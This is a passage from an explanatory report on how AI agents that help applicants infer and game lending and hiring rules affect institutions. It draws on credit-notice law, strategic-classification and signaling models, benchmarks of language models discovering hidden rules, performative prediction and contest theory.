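The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty holds even if a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons accurately. In a second circular, the bureau said that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that these reasons help consumers improve their credit standing or correct mistakes.

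The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. Withdrawing guidance leaves the Act and the regulation in force. The bureau restated the duty in a new circular on May 5, 2026, according to a mortgage trade magazine column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026). The bureau has also cut back other parts of Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over those changes in October.

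An applicant might learn from a notice of this kind that her balances were too high for her credit limits. The notice identifies a feature that counted against her but not its weight, so it helps her improve her finances or game the rule without revealing much of the rule itself. Thousands of notices could show which features most often lead to refusal.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Each refusal will then come with a full list of inputs, which the OpenSCHUFA donors lacked. A group that pooled these records to infer the rule would still need data from some accepted applications for comparison.

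In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, it ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court said that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This kind of explanation is close to the counterfactual explanation that can reveal a linear rule in one answer. The court also left room for protecting trade secrets, by letting an authority or a court decide how much the person may see.

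### When secrecy costs the institution more than it saves

Ghalme and colleagues showed that hiding a rule can make an institution's decisions worse, so these duties do not necessarily reduce accuracy. They considered a firm that has already adjusted its rule for gaming and keeps it secret, while applicants estimate it from other people's results. They define the "price of opacity" as the firm's error rate in this situation minus its error rate if it published the same rule. When the price is positive, the firm would make fewer errors by publishing.

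Hiding the cut-off can cause many wrong decisions. In the earlier worked example, applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.25, so a published cut-off of 0.75 admits exactly the qualified ones, those who start above 0.5. Suppose the lender hides the cut-off and applicants believe it is 0.70. Those who start between 0.45 and 0.70 raise their scores only to 0.70, and those between 0.70 and 0.75 don't raise theirs because they think they are already safe. The lender refuses both groups, which include every qualified applicant who started below 0.75. As a result, 25% of its decisions are wrong because applicants misjudged the cut-off by 0.05.

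Overestimating the cut-off does less damage. If applicants believe it is 0.80, those between 0.50 and 0.55 give up because they think they can't reach it, so the lender gets 5% of its decisions wrong. Many of the others spend more than they need to.

Secrecy does so much harm here because the lender has set its cut-off on the assumption that qualified applicants will game their way over it. If the lender had left the cut-off at 0.5, secrecy could help. Publishing that cut-off lets in every unqualified applicant above 0.25, but if it is secret and applicants believe it is 0.45, the unqualified ones stop short of 0.5 and the lender makes no errors. A lender that has not allowed for gaming may have good reason to keep its rule secret, but it is relying on applicants to guess too low.

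Ghalme and colleagues prove a more general result: publishing the rule is more accurate than hiding it if the share of applicants whose outcome depends on whether the rule is public is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Each outcome that changes when the rule is hidden either corrects a wrong decision or makes a correct one wrong. Hiding the rule can't correct more decisions than the published rule gets wrong, so above this threshold it adds more errors than it removes. In their model, every changed outcome is a refusal of someone the published rule would have accepted.

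They also ran simulations on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, using six features that borrowers could plausibly change. Each simulated borrower estimated the rule from a sample of other people's results. When the samples were small, secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate. With 4,096 results per borrower, it still added about 4 points. They used Prosper's own risk ratings as the truth, so the simulations don't show how many borrowers would have repaid.

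The hidden rule most hurt the borrowers with the least information. At the smallest sample sizes, it rejected roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers whom the published rule would have accepted. One borrower in Prosper's social network qualified on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She learned a distorted version of the rule from them, changed her features to fit it and was rejected.

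AI agents could reduce the price of opacity by pooling many more results than a borrower could get from friends, and by aiming slightly above their estimate of the cut-off. In the worked example, the whole loss would disappear if applicants who believed the cut-off was 0.70 aimed for 0.75. People without agents would still have to guess, so a secret rule might put them at a greater disadvantage than it does now.

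### Telling applicants part of the rule

An institution can also publish part of its rule and keep the rest secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies applicants who start with beliefs about which rule the institution uses and update them when it truthfully rules some out. For example, an employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions.

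In one example, applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those above 1.9 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score costs as much as the distance moved. The best published cut-off is 2, but everyone above 1 gains by reaching it, so the institution is right about only 55% of applicants. Suppose instead that the institution says only that the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. An applicant at 1.8 could move up to 2 at a cost of 0.2, but this would raise her chance of acceptance by only 0.1. Only applicants above 1.9 gain by moving to 2, so if the cut-off is in fact 2, the institution accepts exactly the qualified ones.

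The gain in this example depends on applicants holding a mistaken belief, which agents that share results would soon correct. After a few refusals at 1.8, they would know that the cut-off must be 2, and accuracy would fall back to 55%. Partial disclosure may work for longer if the institution keeps changing the part it hides, as an interviewer does by writing new questions.

Hiding a rule can make it harder for an institution to learn from its mistakes when it revises the rule as applicants arrive one after another, according to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025). In the paper's model, applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones. They may then change their features in ways that no longer help them, which makes it harder for the institution to work out what their original features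 were.

In the worst case, for an institution that doesn't choose its rules at random, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor that depends on how long applicants' memories are or on how many different profiles can be made to look alike. If applicants give each rule 90% of the weight of the one that followed it, the memory factor is 10. Secrecy might add far fewer mistakes for an ordinary lender.

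Drawing each rule at random doesn't make secrecy work either. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) restates an earlier result about this approach. The institution's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, can become rarer over time if it announces each draw before the applicant responds, but may continue at a steady rate if it hides the draw.

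### How well language models find the rule

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether commercial models give good advice about rules they haven't seen. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings. The models received a description of the task but couldn't probe the rule. The researchers compared the results with the best responses predicted by a standard theoretical model that uses the actual rule. The table shows the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

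| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

GPT-5 could score higher than the theoretical response in two settings because that response weighs the score against the effort required, while the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth.

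Loan approval is the exception, and probably the most informative result. GPT-5 gave the conventional advice to reduce debt, raise income and use less of the available credit. In the theoretical response, most of the effort went into taking on more real-estate loans, and some even went into lowering income, because the rule happened to reward it. Nearly all of the resulting gain came from gaming, since borrowers' real qualification rose by only 0.001 in the version where the rule matched the truth. The models did well when common sense matched the rule, but they had no way to discover the rule's quirks.

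All three models are now old, and a more recent test does allow probing. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a series of cases in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. For each case, the model chose one of four actions, and a hidden rule determined how good each action was. Models could also submit their own cases and see the value of all four actions. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. One feature stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third began to count in the opposite direction.

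On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 8. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried about 113 different cases per task, more than any other model, but scored 53. Models scored 9 points higher on average when they could keep as evidence the cases they had already judged, so choosing informative tests was part of the difficulty.

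These scores probably understate what applicants' agents could do. The eight models did not include the strongest available in late 2026, and they had only a calculator for numerical work. An agent that can write and run code could use standard statistical software to fit a simple rule to its results. But the models in the test could design any case and received more information about each one than a lender would give.

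Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6 points and DeepSeek's by almost 15, but barely changed GPT-6 Sol's. A lender that changed its rule without notice might therefore mislead weaker agents but not the best ones. If its cut-off already allowed for gaming, some of the applicants it misled would be qualified people who had aimed to meet the old rule.

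## When does cheap help make good and bad applicants look alike?

Knowing a rule helps weak applicants most when they can produce the features it rewards as easily as strong applicants can. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) called the features applicants can choose to change signals, and those they can't, such as age, indices. He showed that a signal can distinguish strong applicants from weak ones only if weak applicants find it harder to produce. AI agents can help only with signals, and whether their help makes a signal uninformative depends on which applicants can now produce it more easily.

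### Signals have to cost weaker applicants more

In Spence's example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs weaker workers 1 and stronger workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive here. The employer can't see productivity before hiring, so it pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

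Reaching the bar raises a worker's pay by 1. If the bar is above 1 unit of education, weaker workers would spend more to reach it than they gained, so they get no education. If it is below 2 units, stronger workers still gain by reaching it. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. The employer then finds that the educated workers it hires are more productive, as it believed, so it has no reason to change the bar.

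*Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets the cost per unit at c₁ for weaker workers and c₂ for stronger ones. With the wages above, a bar separates the groups if it lies between 1/c₁ and 1/c₂. The table shows how different ways of making help cheaper change Spence's example.

| Change in costs | Cost per unit, weaker workers | Cost per unit, stronger workers | Bars that separate | Least that stronger workers must spend |
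|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 |
| Both fall by 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 to 20 | 0.50 |
| Both fall by 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.67 to 10 | 0.17 |
| Only weaker workers' cost falls | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.67 to 2 | 0.83 |
| Both fall to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None | – |

If the cost of the signal falls by 90% for everyone, the signal stays as informative as before, provided the employer raises the bar tenfold. If the employer leaves the bar at 1.5, both groups reach it easily and the employer overpays the weaker workers until it notices. If both groups' costs instead fall by the same amount, 0.4, the signal even becomes cheaper to use, because stronger workers' costs drop from half of weaker workers' costs to a sixth.

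The signal becomes less useful when help lowers costs more for weaker workers than for stronger ones. If only the weaker workers' cost falls, to 0.6, stronger workers have to spend at least 0.83 to stand out. If the two groups' costs become equal, no bar can separate them. An agent that writes a cover letter for any applicant in a minute comes close to making the costs equal.

Employers can raise their standard for cover letters only so far, like the lender's cut-off in the earlier worked example, because nobody can write a letter ten times as persuasive as a good one. If letters become easy enough to write, strong and weak applicants will send equally persuasive ones (pooling), even if stronger applicants still find them easier to write.

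Stronger workers can gain when a signal fails. If a fifth of the workers are weaker, an employer that can't tell them apart pays everyone 1.8. When education separates the two groups, stronger workers earn 2 but keep at most 1.5 after paying for their education. They gain from pooling here because education doesn't make them more productive and everyone does the same job. An employer that needs to put its best people in the hardest jobs would lose more from pooling, and pooling affects the price of credit differently.

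### When AI adds to what applicants write

Spence's workers know exactly how much education they need, and the employer measures it without error. Real letters and pitches are harder to read. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as a sum of four things:

pitch = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The evaluator wants to know the applicant's expertise but sees only the total. The AI boost, which is how much AI improves a pitch, differs from applicant to applicant. Applicants know their own boost, but the evaluator knows only how boosts vary across the population and whether AI is available.

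Effort does not affect how accurately the evaluator can estimate expertise. An applicant's reward rises with that estimate, so she works until the added reward no longer outweighs the added effort. All applicants stop at the same level of effort, so the evaluator can subtract its effect. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the evaluator could subtract that too, and applicants would be no harder to judge.

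The result depends on how the boost varies, and in particular on its covariance with expertise. The covariance is positive if experts tend to get a larger boost than other people and negative if they tend to get a smaller one. In the model, the evaluator's remaining error is the average squared gap between estimated and actual expertise.

Suppose that expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without reading the pitch, the evaluator can only guess the average, and the error is 1. Reading a pitch written without AI halves it to 0.50, because half of the variation between pitches comes from expertise. Now give applicants an AI tool whose boost has a variance of 2. If C is the covariance between boost and expertise, the error becomes

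1 − (1 + C)² / (4 + 2C)

The table also gives the weight the evaluator puts on the pitch, which is how much the evaluator's estimate of expertise rises when the pitch improves by one unit.

| | Remaining error | Weight on the pitch |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance −1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| AI, covariance 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| AI, covariance 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

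When the covariance between expertise and the AI boost is 0, the boost only adds noise, so a good pitch is weaker evidence of expertise than it was without AI. At −1, AI helps weaker applicants so much more that it cancels the advantage of expertise, and the evaluator learns nothing from the pitch. At 1, an applicant with one more unit of expertise gets, on average, one more unit of boost. This doubles her advantage in the pitch, which more than makes up for the added noise. AI improves screening when the covariance is above about 0.62.

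In principle, a strongly negative covariance could also help the evaluator, because experts' pitches would then be recognisably worse than the rest. That can't happen with these numbers, because it would take a covariance below −1.62 and the variances don't allow one below −1.41. Cowgill and colleagues also think this case is unlikely in practice.

The weight in the table also determines how much effort applicants put into the pitch, because they have less reason to work on it when the evaluator relies on it less. At a covariance of 1, the evaluator makes fewer mistakes than before AI, even though applicants put in a third less effort. Pitches can still look better on average if the boost from AI is larger than the fall in effort, so more polished applications are poor evidence that applicants are trying harder.

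An evaluator also can't reliably judge how informative pitches are by how similar they look. At a covariance of 0, the variance of the pitches doubles from 2 to 4, so an evaluator would see a wider range of pitch quality than before but learn less from it. Evaluators can therefore lose information when applications become more varied, as well as when AI makes them all alike, as some people worry it does.

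Whether AI help improves experts' letters more than other applicants' depends on the tool and on who uses it. An agent that brings every letter up to the same standard improves the worst letters most. If it did this perfectly, employers could learn nothing about expertise from the letters. An agent that asks applicants about their past work might help experts more, because they have more to tell it.

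Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science programmes. She and a professional artist made pictures with and without DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results blind. Both did better with the tool, but it helped the artist more, who could ask for particular techniques and draw comparisons from art history. In the researchers' own experiments with ChatGPT, the covariance was negative among people from English-speaking countries and positive among people from elsewhere.

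The same model can describe a period when only some applicants use AI and the evaluator doesn't know which ones. If the agent adds the same amount to each pitch it helps with, partial adoption is worse for the evaluator than universal adoption. Suppose it adds 2 units, and applicants' use of it is unrelated to their expertise. When nobody uses it, the error is 0.50. When half of applicants do, the boost has a variance of 1, and the error of the best straight-line forecast rises to 0.67. When everybody does, the evaluator can subtract 2 from every pitch, and the error returns to 0.50.

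### How higher stakes muddle a measure

In the model above, the size of the reward does not affect accuracy, because a larger reward makes everyone work harder by the same amount. Accuracy falls if some people respond to rewards more strongly than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can improve on that action.

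A lender that sees only 10% credit utilisation, for example, can't tell a borrower who rarely spends much from one who has spread heavy spending over several cards. Only stronger workers reached the bar in Spence's example, whereas here a good result might come from either quality or skill at gaming the rule.

Scores reflect gaming ability more and quality less when the reward for a high score grows or gaming gets easier. Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and one unit of either adds one point to an applicant's score. Half of the variation in scores then reflects quality. If the stakes double and a unit of gaming ability adds two points, only a fifth does.

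Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a measure to more people can make it less useful to those who already rely on it. If landlords and employers start checking credit records too, consumers have more reason to manage those records, and lenders may learn less from them. In 2017, Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's, suggested that people's efforts to raise their credit scores might have changed what the scores indicated.

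Evidence from Brazil complicates this prediction. *Stakes and Signals* uses a natural experiment in which similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as we would expect if richer students had prepared more. But the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at college.

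Preparation may have made the scores more informative because what helps a student prepare also helps at college. Students may also have taken the low-stakes test less seriously, adding noise to its results. In either case, a measure can become more accurate and less equal at the same time. Gaming ability is sometimes relevant to what an institution wants to know. An employer may value an applicant's skill with AI agents if the job involves using them, but a lender has much less reason to care.

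### Reacting less than the data suggest

If relying heavily on a measure encourages people to game it, an institution can get better information by relying on it less. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik work out how much less. In their model, an institution forecasts each applicant's quality by multiplying a measure by a weight and adding a constant. Applicants then raise the measure in proportion to the weight and to their gaming ability.

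The table uses the paper's main numerical example, in which quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The errors assume the institution subtracts the average amount of gaming.

| Weight | How the institution chooses it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the measure | 1.00 |
| 1 | It uses data from before anyone gamed the measure | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It makes its best response to the gaming that this weight causes | 0.32 |
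| 0.59 | It commits to the weight that works best once applicants have responded | 0.29 |

The naive weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody gamed the measure, but once people do, it is no better than ignoring the measure. An institution that keeps collecting new data and adjusting its weight may end up at 0.68, where its forecast is the best one for the data it sees.

It can still do better by lowering the weight below 0.68. Forecast error for the data as they stand is lowest near 0.68, so a small cut from there does almost no harm to the forecast. The cut also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. This gain outweighs the harm until the weight reaches 0.59.

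Most of the improvement in the table comes from taking account of gaming, which cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.32. Committing to go lower only cuts it further to 0.29. In the Kenyan phone experiment, Björkegren and colleagues compared their manipulation-aware rules with rules that ignored gaming, so the gains they measured don't show how much commitment adds.

Commitment can be worth much more if the best applicants are the least inclined to game. Frankel and Kartik show that in extreme cases of this kind, an institution that can't commit to its decision rule does barely better than if it ignored the measure, while one that can commit makes almost no errors. They mention that less scrupulous online sellers may both buy fake reviews and sell worse products. Borrowers might follow the same pattern if those in the most financial trouble try hardest to improve their scores, though some may lack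 the time or knowledge to do so.

If AI agents double everyone's response to the stakes, the best weight in the example falls from 0.59 to 0.42 and the lowest achievable error rises from 0.29 to 0.46. But agents may also make people more equal in gaming ability. If the spread in ability halves at the same time, the two changes cancel and the best weight stays at 0.59. Cheap agents that everyone uses might therefore do less damage than expensive ones that only some people have.

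Whether an institution should react less depends on what it wants to predict. If that includes gaming ability, as it may have for the Brazilian universities, stronger incentives to game reveal more of what the institution wants to know. In the example, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the institution wants to know, it should commit to a higher weight than it would reach by repeated adjustment.

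### Why the commitment is hard to keep

When an institution keeps its weight at 0.59, applicants respond to the low weight by gaming less, which makes the measure more reliable. The institution can then see that a weight of 0.74 would give the best forecast from the new data. Switching to it would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26 until applicants noticed. Once they responded to the higher weight, the error would rise to 0.37, which is worse than if the institution had never committed to 0.59.

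A lender can break the commitment without anyone deciding to. If it routinely refits its scoring model to recent repayments, the weight will rise automatically, because refitting does not account for how the data would change under a different rule. A manager who wanted to keep the weight low would have to defend a model that performs worse on every current test.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that better accuracy might require government intervention or collusion in competitive markets such as lending, where no single bank gains by making less than full use of applicants' data. They also extrapolate that college admissions would become less accurate as colleges competed more, because each college would make full use of test scores and so encourage students to study for the test.

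A scoring company might be able to make the commitment for lenders. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) models a company such as FICO that combines several features and gives the lender only the total. The company reduces the weight on features where people differ most in gaming ability. To keep the score right on average, it gives other features more weight than the lender would. Even if the lender knows the weights aren't the best ones for the current data, it can't correct them without seeing the features, so it does best to use the score as given.

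In Ball's main example, two features are equally informative without gaming, and each would get a weight of 0.33. People's ability to game the second feature varies twice as much as their ability to game the first. The best score gives the first feature a weight of 0.35 and the second 0.27. If the lender could see both features, it would change these weights to 0.33 and 0.29. People would then game the second feature more, which would undo the company's work.

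The benefit is small in this example. Gaming raises the average squared error from 0.333 to 0.377 when the lender sees both features. Giving the lender only the score reverses about 1% of that increase, and even a lender that could commit to any weights would reverse only about 5%. Ball proves that hiding the features almost always helps, but not that it helps enough to matter.

In credit scoring, the change would probably mean giving more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to current utilisation. Frankel and Kartik suggest doing this if history is harder to manipulate. But American lenders usually receive the credit report along with the score, so a lender that thought the score gave too little weight to utilisation could read the figure in the report and adjust for it.

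## Does the contest between applicants and institutions settle down?

When a lender refits its scoring model to recent loans, it changes the incentives of the next applicants. They adjust to the new model, and the lender gathers data on the results and refits again. The one-shot game described earlier ends after applicants respond once. Over many rounds, the rule may settle or swing back and forth. Even if it settles, applicants may keep spending money on efforts that cancel each other out.

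### When retraining settles and when it cycles

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant to be risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Gaming is another example, because applicants change their features in response to the rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when an institution that keeps retraining on new data will reach a stable rule, one that retraining no longer changes.

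Suppose a lender adds a bonus to the score of anyone with low credit utilisation. Every year it resets the bonus to match how much better those borrowers repaid than others, measured in score points. With no bonus, nobody games utilisation and the repayment gap is 100 points. Each point of bonus attracts enough gaming to shrink the gap by ε points, so the new bonus is 100 minus ε times the old one.

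| Year | Bonus if ε = 0.5 | Bonus if ε = 0.9 | Bonus if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 91 | 100 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 18.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 83.7 | 100 |
| Eventually | 66.7 | 52.6 | Never settles |

When ε is 1, the lender drops the bonus because gaming has made utilisation useless. Applicants then stop gaming, utilisation becomes informative again and the lender brings the bonus back.

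The general result depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity (ε) is the most that the data can move when the rule moves by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that the points in one would have to travel to match the other.
- Strong convexity (γ) is the least curvature of the institution's loss, its measure of error. If γ is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best rule, so the best rule moves less when the data change.
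- Smoothness (β) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the rule moves by one unit. If β is high, a small change in the data can move the best rule a long way.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule if ε is below γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. If the lender's loss is half the squared difference between the bonus and the gap, γ and β are both 1, so the bonus settles whenever ε is below 1. At or above the limit, retraining may still settle, but the researchers constructed cases in which it never does.

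The contest can also cycle because everyone responds at the same point. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An institution that keeps retraining will predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a squared error of 1 every time. If it stopped retraining and always predicted 0.5, its error would be 0.25. A lender could face the same problem if applicants' agents all switched tactics at the same threshold.

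AI agents are likely to raise ε, which measures how strongly applicants respond to a decision rule, because they make features easier to change. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation on 18,357 credit records in which borrowers could change three of ten features: credit utilisation, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. Each change carried a penalty equal to its squared size divided by 2ε, so borrowers did best to move each feature by ε times its weight in the lender's model. If agents cut this penalty to a tenth, ε would be ten times as large. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. The proof that retraining settles covered only the lowest value of ε they tried, so its limit may be stricter than necessary in practice. The study used real credit records but simulated the borrowers' responses.

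*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the limit on ε is higher when only part of the data responds to the rule. In the utilisation example, suppose ε is 1.5 among applicants with agents, and the others never game the rule. The bonus then settles if fewer than two-thirds of applicants use agents, and can cycle if more do. A lender could therefore retrain for years without trouble and then see its rule start to swing because more applicants had begun using agents, even if the agents and its own methods had stayed the same.

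Slower adjustment sometimes helps. With ε at 1, a lender that moved only halfway to each new estimate would go from a bonus of 100 to 50 and stay there. But slower adjustment may not always work. *Performative Prediction* requires a lower ε to guarantee convergence for gradual updates than for full retraining, and leaves open whether gradual updates actually need the lower ε or the difference is a limit of the proof.

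A stable rule isn't necessarily the best one. Frankel and Kartik's example showed that an institution that repeatedly adjusts its rule can end up giving a measure too much weight. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and best rules is at most proportional to ε, so the guarantee weakens as applicants become more responsive.

### The slower side moves first

In the one-shot game, the institution moves first, but Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts. The faster side can finish adjusting before the slower one moves again, so the slower side effectively goes first. If an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to consider how the filter will react. Groups of ride-hailing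 drivers have taken advantage of this order by switching off their apps together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares and then logging back in.

Both sides can be better off when applicants go first. In the paper's simplest case, a lender multiplies a feature by a weight to forecast repayment, and all applicants shift the feature by the same amount. The table uses the paper's formulas with a true weight of 1 and a maximum shift of 2.

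| | Lender adapts more slowly | Lender adapts faster |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by applicants | 2 | 1 |
| Lender's weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in applicants' forecasts | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss that gaming causes the lender | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If the lender retrains quickly, applicants who shift the feature too far will soon face a lower weight on it. They therefore do best to hold back, which lets the lender rely on the feature more. Zrnic and colleagues found a similar pattern for logistic regression, although the advantage disappeared when applicants could shift their features only a little.

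Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to lenders. The forecast has no constant term, so the lender can't subtract a shift that everyone makes, as it could in earlier examples. The model also treats all applicants as one player, but a single borrower among millions has almost no effect on the next weight and would still shift by the full 2 units. Applicants would need to hold back together, which a developer with a very large share of the market might be able to coordinate.

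Agents let applicants adapt faster. A bank that takes a year to approve a new scoring model would be slower than agents that adjust every day, so it would have to choose a rule that could withstand gaming from the start. An insurer that reprices daily might stay ahead of the agents.

### Effort that cancels out

Even under a fixed rule, applicants can waste a lot of money competing with each other. Suppose ten equally good candidates want a job worth 100 to each of them, and each candidate's chance of getting it equals their share of the total spending. Economists call this a lottery contest, and the standard analysis goes back to Gordon Tullock in 1980. If nine candidates spend 9 each, the tenth can expect to gain 100 × s/(s + 81) − s from spending s. This is highest when s is 9, so in equilibrium all ten spend 9. Together they spend 90 competing for a job worth 100, which leaves each with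 an average gain of 1.

If the cost of effort falls to a tenth, each candidate puts in ten times as much effort and still spends 9, and nobody's chances change. But if quality has a ceiling, cheaper effort saves money. The table assumes that no application can benefit from more than 30 units of effort.

| Cost per unit of effort | Effort each, no ceiling | Total spending, no ceiling | Effort each, ceiling of 30 | Total spending, ceiling of 30 |
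|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 90 | 30 | 3 |

At a cost of 0.1, each candidate keeps an average of 7 instead of 1. But every application would be at the ceiling, so employers couldn't use applications to tell candidates apart even if they differed in ability. Candidates might also start competing on something without a ceiling, such as the number of jobs they apply for.

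The result changes if the slightest advantage is enough to win. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which some contestants reach the ceiling and the rest stay out. For example, if reaching the ceiling costs 20 and everyone there has an equal chance of a prize worth 100, only five of the ten candidates can compete without expecting a loss. If AI agents cut the cost to 2, all ten will compete.

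Limiting the number of attempts can also reduce waste. In *Search Contests* (2026), competitors pay for each random draw and the best draw wins, much as an applicant might keep paying an agent for new drafts. With unlimited draws, the competitors together spend the full value of the prize, whatever each draw costs, as long as the total cost of one draw for every competitor is less than the prize. A limit on draws lets them keep some of that value. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that competitors also spend less than the full prize in contests with several rounds, partly because they become discouraged.

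The candidates in these examples are equally able, but *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who differ in ability and can choose between creative and routine effort. More able contestants gain more from creative effort, while routine effort benefits everyone equally and becomes more productive as AI improves. In the model, competition pushes weaker contestants to do more routine work than they would without it. Once AI is capable enough, contestants stop making any creative effort, and their performance no longer reveals who is more able (pooling).

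The researchers compared the model with nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine ones. These competitions took place before ChatGPT's release, so the comparison can't test whether AI causes the predicted collapse.

Qiu and colleagues recommend concentrating rewards on the top performers, because this draws out more creative effort. In Frankel and Kartik's model, however, higher stakes make a measure less informative, which is a reason not to concentrate rewards. One reason for the difference is that people in Qiu's Kaggle model can respond to a bigger prize with effort that the employer wants. A lender that offers a cheaper loan for a better credit score may only get more gaming.

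### Why applicants use agents even if all would prefer a ban

This example again uses the lottery contest without a ceiling, with an agent that costs 0.5 and cuts the cost of effort to a tenth. The table shows one candidate's expected gain, after all costs, depending on how many of the other nine have agents.

| Other candidates with agents | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 80.7 |
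| 1 | 0.01 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 |

A candidate is always better off getting the agent. Once two candidates have one, those without it stop competing because they would spend more than they could win back. When everyone has an agent, each candidate gains 0.5, half of what they would gain if nobody had one. They would all therefore vote for a ban, though none would be the first to give up their agent.

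This holds only if there is no ceiling. With a ceiling of 30 units, each of the ten candidates would gain 6.5 if they all had agents, so they would welcome the agents. In a more realistic contest, strong candidates who had relied on standing out might object.

A similar conflict can arise over which agent to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example of two parties who negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. One party can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the talks more efficient but improves that party's bargaining position. Each party does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the tool is always worth adding. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would have gained more with strong models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23). Banning the tool raises their combined gain from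 7.80 to 8.47, but the party who would have used it gets slightly less, 3.85, and so has good reason to oppose the ban.

### When many applicants act alike

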